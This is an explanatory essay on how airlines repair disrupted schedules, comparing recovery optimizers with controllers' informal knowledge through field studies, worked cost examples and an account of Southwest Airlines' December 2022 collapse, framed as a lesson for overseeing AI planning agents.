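# Airline disruption recovery: what operators know that optimizers miss, and what this means for overseeing AI planning agents

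## How an airline repairs a broken schedule, and who decides what

Airline disruption recovery is the repair of a flight schedule on the day of flight, after a storm, a technical fault or a missing crew has made the original plan impossible to fly. Airlines do this work in an operations control center, where staff delay and cancel flights, swap aircraft and find new crews. Some of them use a recovery optimizer, software that searches for the cheapest feasible repair. Belhadji (2016), in *Modelling and Simulation of Decision-making Processes in Airline Operations Control*, cites research that puts the cost of disruption at 2 to 3 percent of an airline's annual revenue, whereas de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*, cite an industry figure of around 8 percent.

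Software can compare far more repairs than a person can, while people have informal knowledge, which is information that matters to the decision but is missing from the software's data, rules and cost figures. An AI planning agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that draws up plans and may carry them out through other software. Anyone who supervises one has to deal with the same division between software and people, as airlines did long before language models existed.

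### A fault at the hub

Most airlines seat specialist groups for dispatch, maintenance, crews, customer service and air traffic control around one or more operations controllers, according to *Airline Disruption Management*, a study of decision-making in a control center. The controllers decide on delays, cancellations and aircraft swaps across the whole network, and depend on the groups for facts and options.

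In an invented but ordinary case, an aircraft lands at the airline's hub, the airport where most of its flights connect, and is due out again in an hour. The mechanic who meets it finds a hydraulic leak. Feigh (2007) watched a US control center for 35 hours and described in *Contextual Inquiry of a 50 Aircraft Regional Airline Systems Operation Center* how staff pass on such news. The mechanic telephones a maintenance planner, who alerts the shift manager (the operations controller, at the airline Feigh observed). Meanwhile, the planner works out how the fault is treated under the minimum equipment list, the approved list of items that may be out of order on an aircraft that still flies.

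The maintenance desk makes the first decision. According to *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the desk chooses whether to repair a fault or defer the repair, and it takes aircraft out of service and returns them. A controller cannot declare an aircraft fit to fly, even when it is badly needed. Maintenance gives the controller a diagnosis, such as a pump that needs changing, and a time estimate.

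Experienced controllers question repair-time estimates. Belhadji reanalyzed remarks from a 2011 study by Bruce, in which 52 controllers from six control centers thought aloud about prepared problems. In one problem, an aircraft in Paris had a hydraulic leak, and engineers expected that replacing the pump, if needed, would take two hours. Controllers asked whether the diagnosis was sound and whether the two hours were definite. They also asked where the spare part was, whether the weather allowed work outdoors and, if not, whether a hangar was free. Paris was an outstation, an airport away from the airline's base, and Belhadji attributes part of the doubt to second-hand reports and the limits of local technicians. Mechanics and parts are presumably closer at a hub, so there is less to doubt, but repair times there are still uncertain.

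Once the operations controller has the estimate, they choose among waiting for the repair, giving the flight another aircraft, and cancelling. At the airline Feigh observed, only the shift manager and the customer service manager at the next desk could do any of these things. The shift manager had the final word but talked constantly with the duty manager in the hub's tower, who assigned the gates, and often deferred to the duty manager on matters that mainly affected the hub. The aircraft were not interchangeable, because only some had the high-thrust engines or over-water equipment that certain routes required, and the newest ones were not yet certified for Mexico.

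Suppose a suitable aircraft is standing at the next gate. The crew scheduler, who assigns and reassigns pilots and cabin crew, must check whether the crew is qualified on it and can finish the revised flights within its legal working hours. If not, the scheduler looks for a reserve crew or one that can deadhead, which means travel as passengers to where the airline needs them. Of the 104 remarks that Belhadji sorted from the hydraulic problem and another about a late connecting flight, 23 concerned how long a crew could keep working or had to rest, more than any other subject.

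The dispatcher, who plans and follows individual flights, must then replan this one for the replacement aircraft's performance, fuel needs and load, and for the weather at the new departure time. Any of these checks can undo the swap. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) gives a similar example: if the crew cannot take the assignment, the controllers must reconsider the aircraft, and if conditions change while crew control, dispatch and the ground teams are still checking, they must check again. Finally, the captain accepts or refuses the flight plan.

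### Joint responsibility in the United States

A US dispatcher has legal powers as well as planning duties. *Subpart T—Flight Operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for "the preflight planning, delay, and dispatch release of a flight". The release document sets out the conditions under which the flight may go. The captain and dispatcher must both sign it, and the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to do so only if both believe the flight is safe. A dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not hand over the authority to dispatch.

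After departure, the captain and the dispatcher have separate roles. The captain commands the aircraft and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. The dispatcher follows the flight, passes on any information needed for its safety, and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. In an emergency, the captain may deviate from the rules as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency first must tell the captain, get the captain's decision and have it recorded. The dispatcher may declare the emergency and act alone only if the captain cannot be reached. Whoever declares the emergency must send the regulator a written report on any deviation from the rules.

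The FAA says it requires this arrangement because two people who must agree will make fewer errors. It also wants to keep commercial pressure away from them. After a fatal accident in January 2000, US investigators recommended that airlines stop suggesting that a flight continue for the sake of the schedule. In guidance issued after the accident, the FAA tells airlines that business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher.

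This protection covers only the safety of one flight, though. Under the same guidance, company management may cancel flights in advance for lack of aircraft, crews or airport capacity without asking the dispatcher. In the case of the leaking pump, the choice between waiting and swapping is mostly about money, punctuality and the rest of the day's flights, and the rule doesn't require a second person to approve it. A crew scheduler who believes that a plan will leave crews in the wrong cities tomorrow cannot block it by refusing to sign, as a dispatcher can with a flight they consider unsafe. The dispatcher may have a smaller role outside the United States. Belhadji reports that at European airlines the aircraft control desk does most of the flight monitoring.

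### Aircraft, then crews, then passengers

Researchers split the repair into three problems, which Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, define along these lines:

- Aircraft recovery changes the rotations, a rotation being the sequence of flights assigned to one aircraft. It does so by delaying, cancelling, swapping or flying an empty aircraft to where it is needed, at the lowest cost that maintenance, turnaround times and airport capacity permit.
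- Crew recovery takes the repaired flights as given and finds a legal crew for each.
- Passenger recovery takes flights and crews as given and finds seats for people whose journeys no longer work, while keeping late arrivals, missed connections and compensation low.

Control centers usually reassign aircraft first, then crews, then passengers. Aircraft are scarce and expensive to move. Pilots are licensed for particular aircraft types, so a crew scheduler needs to know the aircraft before choosing the pilots, and the airline can't rebook passengers until it knows which flights will operate. Research also began with aircraft. *Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the work back to a 1984 model that could only delay flights when an aircraft broke down.

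An example from the same review shows the weakness of the sequence. Aircraft 1 is to fly flights 1 and 2, aircraft 2 is to fly flights 3 and 4, and flight 3 is running late. Without a change, flight 4 will leave late too. If the aircraft swap their second flights, aircraft 1 can take flight 4 on time and aircraft 2 can take flight 2 when it arrives. Wu and colleagues let each crew stay with its aircraft, which makes the swap look almost harmless. But both crews now have a second flight they weren't rostered for. One may end the day in another city or run out of legal hours, and in many schedules the crew was going to leave the aircraft at that point anyway. De Bruin and colleagues note that a delay that suits the aircraft plan can also push the crew past its duty limit, and then the aircraft plan fails as well. When separate programs handle the steps in the sequence, the second may detect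 the conflict only after the airline has acted on the first program's plan. Southwest Airlines had separate tools for aircraft and crews in December 2022.

Solving everything at once avoids this but takes longer. De Bruin and colleagues, several of whom work at KLM, want a complete plan computed within a few minutes, because passengers, ground staff, the airport and air traffic control all have to adjust to it. They say earlier integrated models typically take up to 15 or 20 minutes. In the meantime, options disappear. The spare aircraft at the next gate leaves on its own flight, the waiting crew uses up its duty hours, and passengers miss their connections. Rodrigues and colleagues observe that under such pressure controllers tend to settle for the first workable plan they find.

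### What a recovery optimizer computes

Optimizers differ in method, but most fit one description. Let *s* be the current state of the airline: where each aircraft and crew is, what is broken and until when. Let *X*(*s*) be the set of plans that are possible from there, and let *C*(*x*, *s*) be the cost of plan *x*. The optimizer then looks for the plan that will

minimize *C*(*x*, *s*) over all *x* in *X*(*s*).

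In the KLM model the cost is a sum over the whole schedule:

total cost = cost of flying each flight with its assigned aircraft + cost of moving passengers who do not fit on a smaller aircraft + cost of cancellations + cost of delays + cost of missed connections.

The cost of delaying a flight rises in steps as the delay gets longer, but a longer delay can sometimes lower the total cost by letting more passengers make the flight.

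Constraints determine which plans are possible. An aircraft needs enough time between flights. Crews must stay within their duty and rest limits and be licensed for the aircraft they fly, and the aircraft must be authorized for the destination. Every aircraft and crew member must start the next task where the last one ended, and a flight without an aircraft or crew is cancelled. Rodrigues and colleagues add limits on airport slots. These limits tighten during a ground delay program, an air traffic measure that holds flights at their origin and gives them later arrival slots at a congested airport.

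There are far too many possible plans to list. De Bruin and colleagues search them by simulated annealing. The program makes a small change to a plan and keeps it if it lowers the cost. To avoid getting stuck, it also occasionally keeps a change that raises the cost, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Rodrigues and colleagues instead write the problem as linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a general-purpose solver. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies et al., 2026) describes the solver that Swiss International Air Lines (SWISS) uses.

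On KLM data, the annealing program resolved disruptions within 30 seconds and cut passenger-related costs by 40 percent compared with letting each delay run on into the next flight. That is a large saving, but a good controller would not simply let the delays run on. Rodrigues and colleagues, who all list the company Quantumz.io as an affiliation, report that their own system recovers schedules at lower cost than manual or step-by-step methods. They also concede that control centers have been slow to adopt such models, partly because of incompatible computer systems.

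### Where missing knowledge enters

An optimizer that searches perfectly can still return a bad plan, because it finds the cheapest plan given *s*, *X* and *C*. Missing knowledge can affect each of these.

The recorded state may be wrong. The KLM model gives every maintenance task fixed start and end times and treats the aircraft as unavailable between them. If the mechanic has just discovered that the replacement pump does not fit, the end time is wrong, and so is every plan that relies on it. Feigh saw how such errors can arise. Each night the maintenance staff sent their schedule as a spreadsheet, and the shift manager checked it against the scheduling display and typed in the differences. The maintenance software often showed the wrong expiry date for a deferred repair because it started counting at a different moment than the FAA did.

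Sometimes the best repair is outside *X*, because an optimizer can propose only the kinds of repair that somebody has written into it. The KLM model cannot plan deadheading, does not include reserve duties for crews and assumes that aircraft always fly at their planned speed. These simplifications are deliberate and make the search smaller. Bruce's controllers, by contrast, thought of asking another airline for a spare part, flying technicians out to the aircraft, speeding up a flight, and parking two aircraft side by side so that passengers could change quickly.

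Costs are even harder to estimate. Belhadji notes that the loss of passengers' goodwill is hard to calculate because it depends on whether they will book again. In the late-flight problem that Bruce gave the controllers, the connecting passengers included a ministerial delegation of 55, whom a standard charge per missed connection would count as 55 ordinary travelers. Reserve aircraft and crews are also hard to price. Using one now may look cheap, but it leaves the airline with fewer reserves for the next breakdown, and how much that matters depends on what the controller expects from the rest of the day.

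Finally, an optimizer may use a single number where it should use a range. Optimization can account for uncertainty. De Bruin and colleagues mention a 2015 model that treats maintenance as uncertain, assigning aircraft or cancelling flights immediately and setting the delays later. But such a model still needs probabilities, and the best evidence about this particular pump may be something only the mechanic knows.

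### A one-hour repair that may take four

In an invented example, the maintenance database lists one hour for a repair. Waiting costs 10,000 per hour and swapping the aircraft costs 18,000, so the optimizer proposes to wait.

The controller has telephoned the mechanic and come away thinking that there is a probability *p* that the job will take four hours. Waiting then costs 10,000 with probability 1 − *p* and 40,000 with probability *p*, which on average is

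10,000(1 − *p*) + 40,000*p* = 10,000 + 30,000*p*.

The swap is better once the average cost of waiting exceeds 18,000, which happens when *p* is greater than 8/30, or about 0.27. At *p* = 0.5, waiting costs 25,000 on average, so an override (when a person rejects or changes the tool's proposal) saves 7,000. At *p* = 0.1, waiting costs 13,000, so the same override loses 5,000. A controller can therefore be wrong to override the tool even when acting on true information that the database lacks.

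The threshold also depends on which options the airline considers. Suppose it can wait one hour and, if the aircraft is still not ready, swap it then at the same price. That plan costs 10,000 if the repair goes well and 28,000 if it does not.

| Probability of a four-hour repair | Wait until repaired | Swap now | Wait one hour, then swap if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 18,000 | 11,800 |
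| 0.3 | 19,000 | 18,000 | 15,400 |
| 0.4 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 17,200 |
| 0.6 | 28,000 | 18,000 | 20,800 |

With the extra option, swapping immediately is best only when *p* exceeds about 0.44. That option exists only if the second aircraft will still be there in an hour, which a controller may know from glancing at the departures and calling the tower.

Giving the tool a better average does not always help either. Suppose that a four-hour wait also exhausts the crew's legal hours and that a new crew costs another 20,000. At *p* = 0.2, the average repair time is 1.6 hours. An optimizer given only this figure prices waiting at 16,000 and proposes to wait. The true average cost is 20,000, because the optimizer has left out the 20% chance of needing a new crew.

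### Three ways a person's judgment can lose

Suppose the controller correctly estimates *p* at 0.5, the later swap is not available, and the airline still waits. It has given up an expected 7,000. How the airline came to wait matters for preventing the same loss next time.

The controller may have objected and been overruled, either because a supervisor preferred the optimizer's figure or because company procedure put the plan into effect regardless. In that case, the controller lacked the authority to stop the plan. US law addresses this problem for safety by requiring two signatures, but it doesn't address it for the cost of a delay. An open disagreement is at least easy to study afterwards if somebody wrote it down.

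It is also possible that the controller never objected. A finished plan and its price appeared on the screen while three other problems were waiting, and the controller either did not call the mechanic or called and gave the answer too little weight. In this case the proposal shaped the controller's decision, but the log will show only that the controller agreed with the tool, as it would if the controller had checked everything and found the plan good. A stronger right of veto would not help, because the controller does not want to use it.

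In the remaining case, the controller knows better and has the authority to act, but cannot get the knowledge into the tool in time. The repair field accepts only one number, so the controller cannot enter "one hour or four, even odds". For a single leaking pump, the controller can work around this. With the simple costs above, entering the average, 2.5 hours, would be enough to make the optimizer propose the swap. With dozens of aircraft and crews out of place, the typing takes too long. At the airline Feigh observed, entering a new flight meant moving between several windows, and after every aircraft swap the shift manager had to run a report, paste it into an email and record the change again in the shift log. Station staff often did not answer the phones that the control center used for urgent questions. The reporting fell behind during the busiest hours of her visit, even though the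 airline had few shortages of crews or aircraft and little trouble with the weather that week.

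## What controllers know that is not in the data: studies inside control centers

An airline cannot add controllers' knowledge to its recovery optimizer until someone finds out what they know. Controllers rarely write this knowledge down, and they have no time to explain it during a disruption. Researchers have therefore sat beside them during their shifts, or asked them to think aloud while solving invented disruptions.

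### Real shifts and staged disruptions

Feigh and Pritchett (2007), in *Airline Command and Control*, describe more than 80 hours with operations controllers at four US airlines, large and small, between 2004 and 2006. Feigh's 35 hours at a regional airline fall at the end of that period and are probably part of the total. The researchers questioned controllers at their desks, as an apprentice would question a master. Most of the data the controllers wanted was one command or click away. They also knew what information was missing from the computers and which colleague to ask for it. They rarely used the optimization software of the time, which mainly helped with trouble affecting a whole airport or region. It offered little help with single-flight problems, which often came up at the last minute. Tools have changed since then, so the study is better evidence about controllers than about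 software.

A later field study, *Airline Disruption Management*, draws on over 240 hours of observation at one Brazilian airline with about 900 flights a day. Around 100 people worked in its control center. The researchers spoke informally with 26 members of staff, recorded 18 further interviews, and asked eight very experienced managers and specialists about the hardest disruptions of their careers. Earlier researchers had concentrated on operations controllers, but this study also observed staff at the maintenance, crew, dispatch and passenger desks. Those staff solved some problems themselves and never told the operations controller, so an airline that interviewed only its controllers would miss part of what its control center staff know.

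Real disruptions are hard to compare because no two are alike, so in *Using Simulations to Investigate decision-making in Airline Operations*, Bruce and Gray gave every controller the same invented problems. The remarks that Belhadji reanalyzed come from this research. The 52 controllers came from five Asia-Pacific control centers, or six by Belhadji's count. Each worked through problems of rising difficulty while the researcher played the rest of the airline and answered questions about crews, passengers and weather. Ten current or retired senior managers helped write the problems, and Bruce had spent more than 16 years as an operations controller.

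Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015), in *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, also asked people to think aloud, but about a single severe and unfamiliar event. At one European airline, ten operations controllers and five duty managers, who supervise the controllers, each planned for a winter storm that would sharply reduce the number of flights their airport could handle. Two of the airline's most proficient decision-makers later ranked the 15 plans from best to worst.

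Belhadji's thesis is one of several on the subject from Delft University of Technology. *A decision support system for airline disruption management at KLM Cityhopper* (Aslan, 2016) analyzes how controllers at KLM's regional subsidiary, which had 47 aircraft, repair the schedule. Other students simulated controllers in software. *Socio-Technical Agent-Based Modelling of Decision-Making in an Airline Operational Control Center* (Koch, 2021) models KLM Cityhopper's response if London City Airport closed while a flight was on its way there, and the company's controllers advised on the model. *The Effect of Relationship Biases on AOCC Performance* (Soengas, 2021) models a mechanical fault, as Belhadji's thesis does. Such simulations work out the consequences of the modeller's assumptions about controllers, but they cannot confirm that real controllers behave that way.

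### How an experienced controller reaches a decision

The Brazilian researchers and Soengas both use the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed to describe how experts decide under pressure. In this model, an experienced person notices signs that a situation resembles one they have met before. From the resemblance they infer which goals are realistic, which details matter and what will probably happen next. They also think of an action that has worked in such cases and imagine carrying it out. If they foresee no serious trouble, they go ahead. Otherwise they adjust the action or think of another, so they may never compare two options side by side. When events do not develop as expected, they ask themselves whether they have misread the situation.

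One participant in the storm exercise wanted to cancel short return flights on which the crew stays with the aircraft, such as those to Paris and Manchester, which the airline flew several times a day. Cancelling both directions leaves the aircraft and its crew together at the base, and the passengers may be able to take a later flight. With this rule of thumb, the controller can deal with several constraints at once without having to work through them during the storm.

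Recognition can help even when the whole event is new. Richters and colleagues had checked that nothing comparable to the storm in their study had happened in the previous ten years. Most participants split it into parts they knew, such as crews running out of hours or airports closing for the night. Of their statements while planning, 49 percent were about understanding the situation and only 17 percent about weighing options. The Brazilian researchers also found that staff mostly combined or adapted what had worked on smaller problems, and rarely saw a completely new solution.

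### What the tools did not know

Controllers can better judge a repair estimate if they know where it came from. In Brazil, the maintenance desk sometimes passed on incomplete information or a wrong diagnosis. Its repair times were also imprecise, partly because staff had trouble understanding the English-language manuals. People in the control center made a point of asking for news from airports that had caused problems before. Weather forecasts are uncertain too. One participant in the storm exercise called a 40 percent chance of a short spell of bad weather "a fairly uncertain probability", but still wanted a plan ready, because without one the operation would stop if the weather came.

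Controllers also know what a particular airport can handle. In the storm exercise, one participant expected the airline's own de-icing capacity, rather than the runways, to limit the number of flights. The Brazilian airline had a procedure called "priority operations", in which a supervisor in the control center tells most of the staff at a small airport to drop their other work and get one aircraft out. It can save ten minutes of a 30-minute stop, though some interviewees thought it worked only for small aircraft or flights with few passengers. During priority operations, the staff stop entering flight information and checking in passengers for later flights, so the control center gets less warning of the next problem. An optimizer that only took ten minutes off the stop would not account for this.

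Crews have some say too. Aslan reports that crew schedulers at KLM Cityhopper could ask people who were off duty whether they were willing to work. In Brazil, schedulers asked crews to work longer, within the legal limits, to avoid using up a standby crew. Whether they agree depends on the person and the day. However, Aslan ranks such consent low in importance among the things crew schedulers consider.

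Some rules allow more options than a planning tool may include. Scheduled maintenance at KLM Cityhopper was either definite or indefinite, and the airline could move the indefinite kind, but the KLM optimizer treats maintenance times as fixed. Brazilian staff postponed minor maintenance to free aircraft, knowing that if they did so too often, too many aircraft would need work at once. If a cabin attendant fell ill, a flight could still leave if it had few enough passengers. Brazilian dispatchers also found a way to use an aircraft whose anti-ice system was out of order, by planning a route away from forecast icing. All of this is within the rules, but the Brazilian researchers also cite work by Igbo, who found that controllers renegotiate rules as a disruption gets worse, which an airline may not want its software to do.

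The Brazilian airline kept its own team at the government air traffic center that manages arrival and departure slots. The team could tell colleagues about another airline's aircraft stuck on a runway before they heard about it elsewhere, and could speed up clearances for extra flights. At the US airline that Feigh visited, the shift manager often telephoned the national command center because the slot-swapping software had nothing to swap when only one of the airline's flights was affected. These examples are about getting news early. There is much less evidence that controllers can predict what air traffic control will do next.

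Some passengers matter for reasons that a standard delay cost is unlikely to cover. The customer desk at the Brazilian airline dealt with people who had just had surgery and with organs on their way to a transplant. At KLM Cityhopper, by contrast, much of what the controller didn't know about passengers was in a computer. A program showed the cost of a delay in five-minute steps, including rebooking, compensation and future business the airline might lose. But only a colleague employed by the parent company, KLM, could see it. The controller had to ask that colleague about each possible delay or cancellation, and could check only a handful when time was short.

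Knowing whom to ask is also useful, because no one person has all the other information controllers need. In one case in Brazil, bad weather closed several airports, and a captain headed for another airport near his destination, from which the passengers could continue by road. The crew then warned the control center that they were nearing their daily limit on working hours. If they landed at that airport, they would have to rest for 12 hours, and the town had no rooms for them. Another crew also needed the aircraft at the hub for four more flights that night. The controllers asked the captain to return to the hub, so the passengers did not reach their destination, but the later flights could go ahead.

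### What could be entered as data

Controllers make some impressive decisions without relying on informal knowledge. On another evening in Brazil, the control center cancelled a flight that was ready to leave the hub on time and sent the aircraft empty, with a new crew, to an airport about an hour away. More than 100 passengers went to a hotel so that over 500 others could complete their journeys on time. An optimizer that can cancel flights and move empty aircraft could find the same solution from the schedule and the passenger numbers.

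In other cases, the airline has the data but has not connected it to the tool. One participant in the storm exercise used a program that listed flights to cancel but had no link to the crew schedule, so the participant had to ask the crew schedulers each time whether they could manage the cancellations. Connecting the two systems would remove much of this work, just as giving Cityhopper's controller access to the passenger costs would.

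Most kinds of knowledge described in these studies could be partly recorded. The division below is inferred from the studies' examples, and none of the researchers tested it.

| Kind of knowledge | What a database could hold | What still takes a call or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| How far to trust an estimate | Past estimates and actual repair times at each airport | How sure the mechanic is about this fault |
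| What an airport can handle | Hotel rooms, parking positions, de-icing capacity | Whether its staff can drop other work now |
| What a crew will agree to | Legal and contractual limits | Whether this person will work on a day off |
| Which rules leave room | Which maintenance tasks can move | How many postponed tasks are too many |
| What air traffic control will do | Published slots and closures | News of a blocked runway before the official notice |
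| Which passengers matter most | Connections, delay costs, known medical needs | Whether a late arrival would defeat the purpose of the trip |

Some items in the last column don't exist until somebody asks. Nobody knows whether a crew scheduler's colleague will give up a day off until the scheduler asks, and the answer may be different tomorrow. A better database of past answers would help estimate the chances, but the scheduler would still have to ask. The crew's warning about their hours is slightly different, because a computer with the right flight and duty times could have calculated the limit, although in this case the crew raised it.

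The judgments are also difficult because people can often state a rule of thumb but not the signs that make them use it. A controller can easily write down "cancel the short return flights", but it is harder to say how bad a forecast must look before the rule applies, or when to stop cancelling. Richters and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot easily see what leads a controller to a good solution, and recommend that researchers study those signs as well as the general pattern of decisions.

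Sometimes an airline does turn experience into procedure. A freight aircraft's landing gear once collapsed on the only runway at the Brazilian airline's main hub, closing the runway for days. Staff moved flights, crews, parts and mechanics to smaller airports nearby and ran regular shuttles between them and the hub. The plan was expensive and hard to organize, but it worked, and the airline later adopted it for all its hubs.

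### Where experienced controllers go wrong

The storm exercise gives less support than one might expect to the worry that a person who acts on the first workable plan may miss a better one. Richters and colleagues distinguished between participants who reasoned through each step and those who jumped from a sign directly to an action. About 69 percent of the moves were jumps. The more step-by-step reasoning participants used, the lower the judges tended to rank their plans, with a rank correlation of −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants who compared more options did not tend to produce better plans either.

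Perhaps only the controllers who didn't recognize the parts of the problem had to reason through every step, so this result does not mean that controllers should think less. The study was also small, testing several correlations on only 15 people. The judges read short summaries of plans that nobody had carried out. They worked at the same airline and may have preferred plans like their own. One had taken part in the exercise two years earlier, though he did not recognize the scenario.

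The large differences between the plans are more worrying. The judges thought the best were excellent and the worst relatively poor, although all but one of the participants had at least 3,000 hours in their current job. Controllers at this airline face a disruption on that scale only one to three times a year, and the airline did not formally review their decisions afterwards. A controller can therefore work there for years without learning whether their storm plans are good.

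Controllers may also rely too much on their old jobs when they assess a problem. In Bruce and Gray's preliminary results, people who had once drawn up crew rosters tended to start with the crews, and people from ground handling tended to start with congestion at the airport. Richters and colleagues noticed something similar. The Brazilian researchers could not confirm it, and thought that the mix of backgrounds in their team of six controllers and their supervisors kept such bias small. Both findings can be true, because Bruce and Gray tested people alone, while the Brazilian controllers could correct one another. One controller in Bruce and Gray's exercise could not solve a problem without his co-workers.

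The same narrowness can affect whole departments. In Koch's model, the crew desk tries to change the crew schedule as little as possible, while the commercial desk tries to keep passengers' journeys intact, so they often have to compromise. Koch found that controllers preferred different repairs from those the airline's cost model rated best, and thinks this is why they hesitate to accept the tool's proposals. The disagreement alone does not show who is right, because the controllers may know something that the cost model leaves out, or each desk may be protecting its own part of the schedule. SWISS has used a more direct test, comparing its solver with a veteran controller.

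Poor personal relationships can also hinder recovery. Soengas simulated controllers who had fallen out and so trusted each other less or avoided talking. Some of these pairs clearly made the repair worse, while others made almost no difference. The harm fell on the person who needed information from the other. The result is plausible, but Soengas built the reluctance to cooperate into the model and did not measure it in a control center. The Brazilian researchers found signs that good relationships between desks led to better use of aircraft and crews. Because controllers get so much informal knowledge only by asking for it, reluctance to call a colleague can be as much of a problem as a missing database field. In Belhadji's simulation, when information failed to arrive, other controllers did unnecessary work or the airline chose an expensive repair it did not need.

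Good judgment is not enough when controllers have too much to do. One Brazilian interviewee said that after six hours of heavy disruption, colleagues arriving for the next shift could sometimes see solutions that the tired team had missed. Another employee remembered a communications failure that stopped flight documents from reaching crews, on a day when bad weather also closed the main hub for two hours. Dispatchers, who normally prepared a flight about every 12 minutes, could not redo the documents for delayed flights and prepare the next ones at the same time. The airline cancelled flights that had passengers, crews, fuel and slots because the paperwork was not ready.

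### Why recollections are weak evidence

The researchers know about the communications failure and the blocked runway only from people's memories, and the communications failure happened when the airline was smaller. They observed the captain's return to the hub and the cancellation of the evening flight directly, so those two cases are stronger evidence. The eight long interviews have a further weakness, because the researchers asked for the most challenging events of each person's career. Such events show what controllers can do in extreme situations, but they may not be typical of everyday work.

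Bruce and Gray learned little from reports collected after the event. They had asked six controllers at an Australian airline to fill in a questionnaire after each disruption or at the end of the shift. Some disruptions lasted several shifts, so no one person had made all the decisions. When several happened together, it was hard to tell which decision belonged to which disruption. The researchers also could not check whether the answers were accurate, and controllers did not want to answer questions while they were busy. Bruce and Gray gave up the method and built their simulated problems instead.

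Hindsight can also distort controllers' explanations. Suppose a controller swaps out an aircraft whose repair is estimated at one hour, and the repair takes four. The controller later says that estimates from that airport are never reliable. That may have been the reason for the swap, or the controller may always swap when a spare aircraft is available and have thought of the airport's record only after the repair overran. The explanation would be the same in either case. If the repair had taken one hour, the controller might not have mentioned the airport, and nobody would have learned of the mistaken doubt. A collection of such stories will therefore make controllers' hunches look more accurate than they are.

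Thinking aloud reduces the problem, because people say what they are considering before they know the result. But Bruce and Gray cite an older study in which most of the chess players found that talking slowed their thinking and made it more explicit, which is a concern when studying quick recognition. Some of the people in the storm exercise also felt that it lacked the urgency and responsibility of a real disruption, and in Bruce and Gray's exercise the researcher was always there to answer questions, unlike the station staff at Feigh's airline. Staged problems are therefore good evidence of what controllers want to know, but weaker evidence of what they manage to find out and use in a real disruption. To learn that, an airline would need controllers to note their reasons when they decide, before anyone knows how long the repair will take.

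## Southwest Airlines, December 2022: two optimizers and lost crews

In late December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,700 flights and stranded about 2 million passengers. A winter storm started the disruption, but other airlines recovered within days while Southwest's problems grew. By the end, Southwest had aircraft and crews who could legally fly them, but neither its software nor its crew schedulers could match the two.

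Both totals come from Murray (2023), *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, written testimony that Casey Murray, president of the Southwest pilots' union, gave to a US Senate committee six weeks after the event. His timeline is detailed, but he represented one side of a dispute. The union blamed management for the collapse and, according to the airline blog Cranky Flier's *Three Months Later, Southwest Has an Action Plan*, was also demanding a new contract. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) gives totals close to the union's, with more than 16,900 flights cancelled or significantly delayed and over two million passengers affected between 21 December and 2 January. The company's version comes mainly from its chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), whose testimony at the same hearing has the same title.

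### Two tools for one schedule

Southwest's dispatch department repaired the flight schedule with Baker, a program the airline had written itself. Baker searched for the best changes to aircraft and passenger routes but, Murray says, took little account of crews. The crew schedulers had a separate program, Crew Optimization, which staff called SkySolver and which GE Aerospace also supplies to other airlines. SkySolver looked for pilots and flight attendants independently, so Southwest had to reconcile three solutions, one each for aircraft, pilots and flight attendants.

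Baker took so little account of crews that it could produce plans no crew could fly. On most days this is manageable because few flights change, and the crew schedulers either find a crew or ask dispatch for another plan. Watterson says that Southwest's technology regularly produced new aircraft solutions during routine disruptions.

A large disruption was harder to repair at Southwest than at an airline with hubs. Southwest's flights ran from point to point, and crews generally worked three-day sequences across the network. A cancelled flight could therefore leave a crew in one city and their next flight in another. But Murray defends the point-to-point network and blames the way Southwest connected crews to aircraft.

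Three weeks before the storm, Southwest's leaders publicly disagreed about the airline's tools. *‘We’re behind,’ Southwest CEO admitted just a month ago* (Schlangenstein and Beene, 2022) reports that chief executive Bob Jordan told journalists on 30 November that the airline had outgrown its tools. When Southwest reassigned a crew, he said, somebody had to call them or chase them down in the airport. At the same event, Watterson called the scheduling system "the best in the world".

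### 20 to 23 December: the storm reaches two crew bases

On Tuesday 20 December, managers told the union that Chicago Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights. They thought they had plenty of time to process the cancellations. By Murray's account, they put no extra crew schedulers on reserve and did not offer extra pay for overtime early enough. Southwest also had too few covers to protect its engines from the cold.

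On Wednesday, the airline still expected to keep all its crew bases open. That night Denver had heavy snow, quarter-mile visibility and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). Fortune (2022) reports that the vice president of ground operations declared an operational emergency there after an unusually high number of employees missed work. The delays used up pilots' working hours and made them miss connections to later flights. Watterson says the weather was worse than forecast, and that Southwest had to cancel almost all its Denver flights from Wednesday evening until Friday morning.

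Chicago Midway followed at midday on Thursday and stayed almost shut until the end of Friday. Denver and Midway were Southwest's two largest stations, and a quarter of its crews were based there. When a crew could not start its three days of work, every later flight in its sequence also lost its crew. The crew schedulers had already built plans around the delays, duty limits and rest periods. According to Murray, an unexpected wave of late cancellations on Thursday forced them to start over.

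Murray says that on Friday 23 December, Baker produced a recovery plan that did not match the available crews. In a memo, the vice president of flight operations blamed sick calls, fatigue and a shortage of pilots willing to work overtime. Murray replies that, to save money, Southwest had been using its reserve pilots before its overtime volunteers, and reversed the order only that day. He concedes that the change may have made no difference by then.

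### 24 to 29 December: the crews go missing

Watterson says the weather problem became a crew problem on Saturday 24 December. The storm was moving east and disrupting more airports. Communication between the control center, the stations and the crew schedulers deteriorated. Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well ahead of departure, but now it was cancelling them a few at a time, close to departure.

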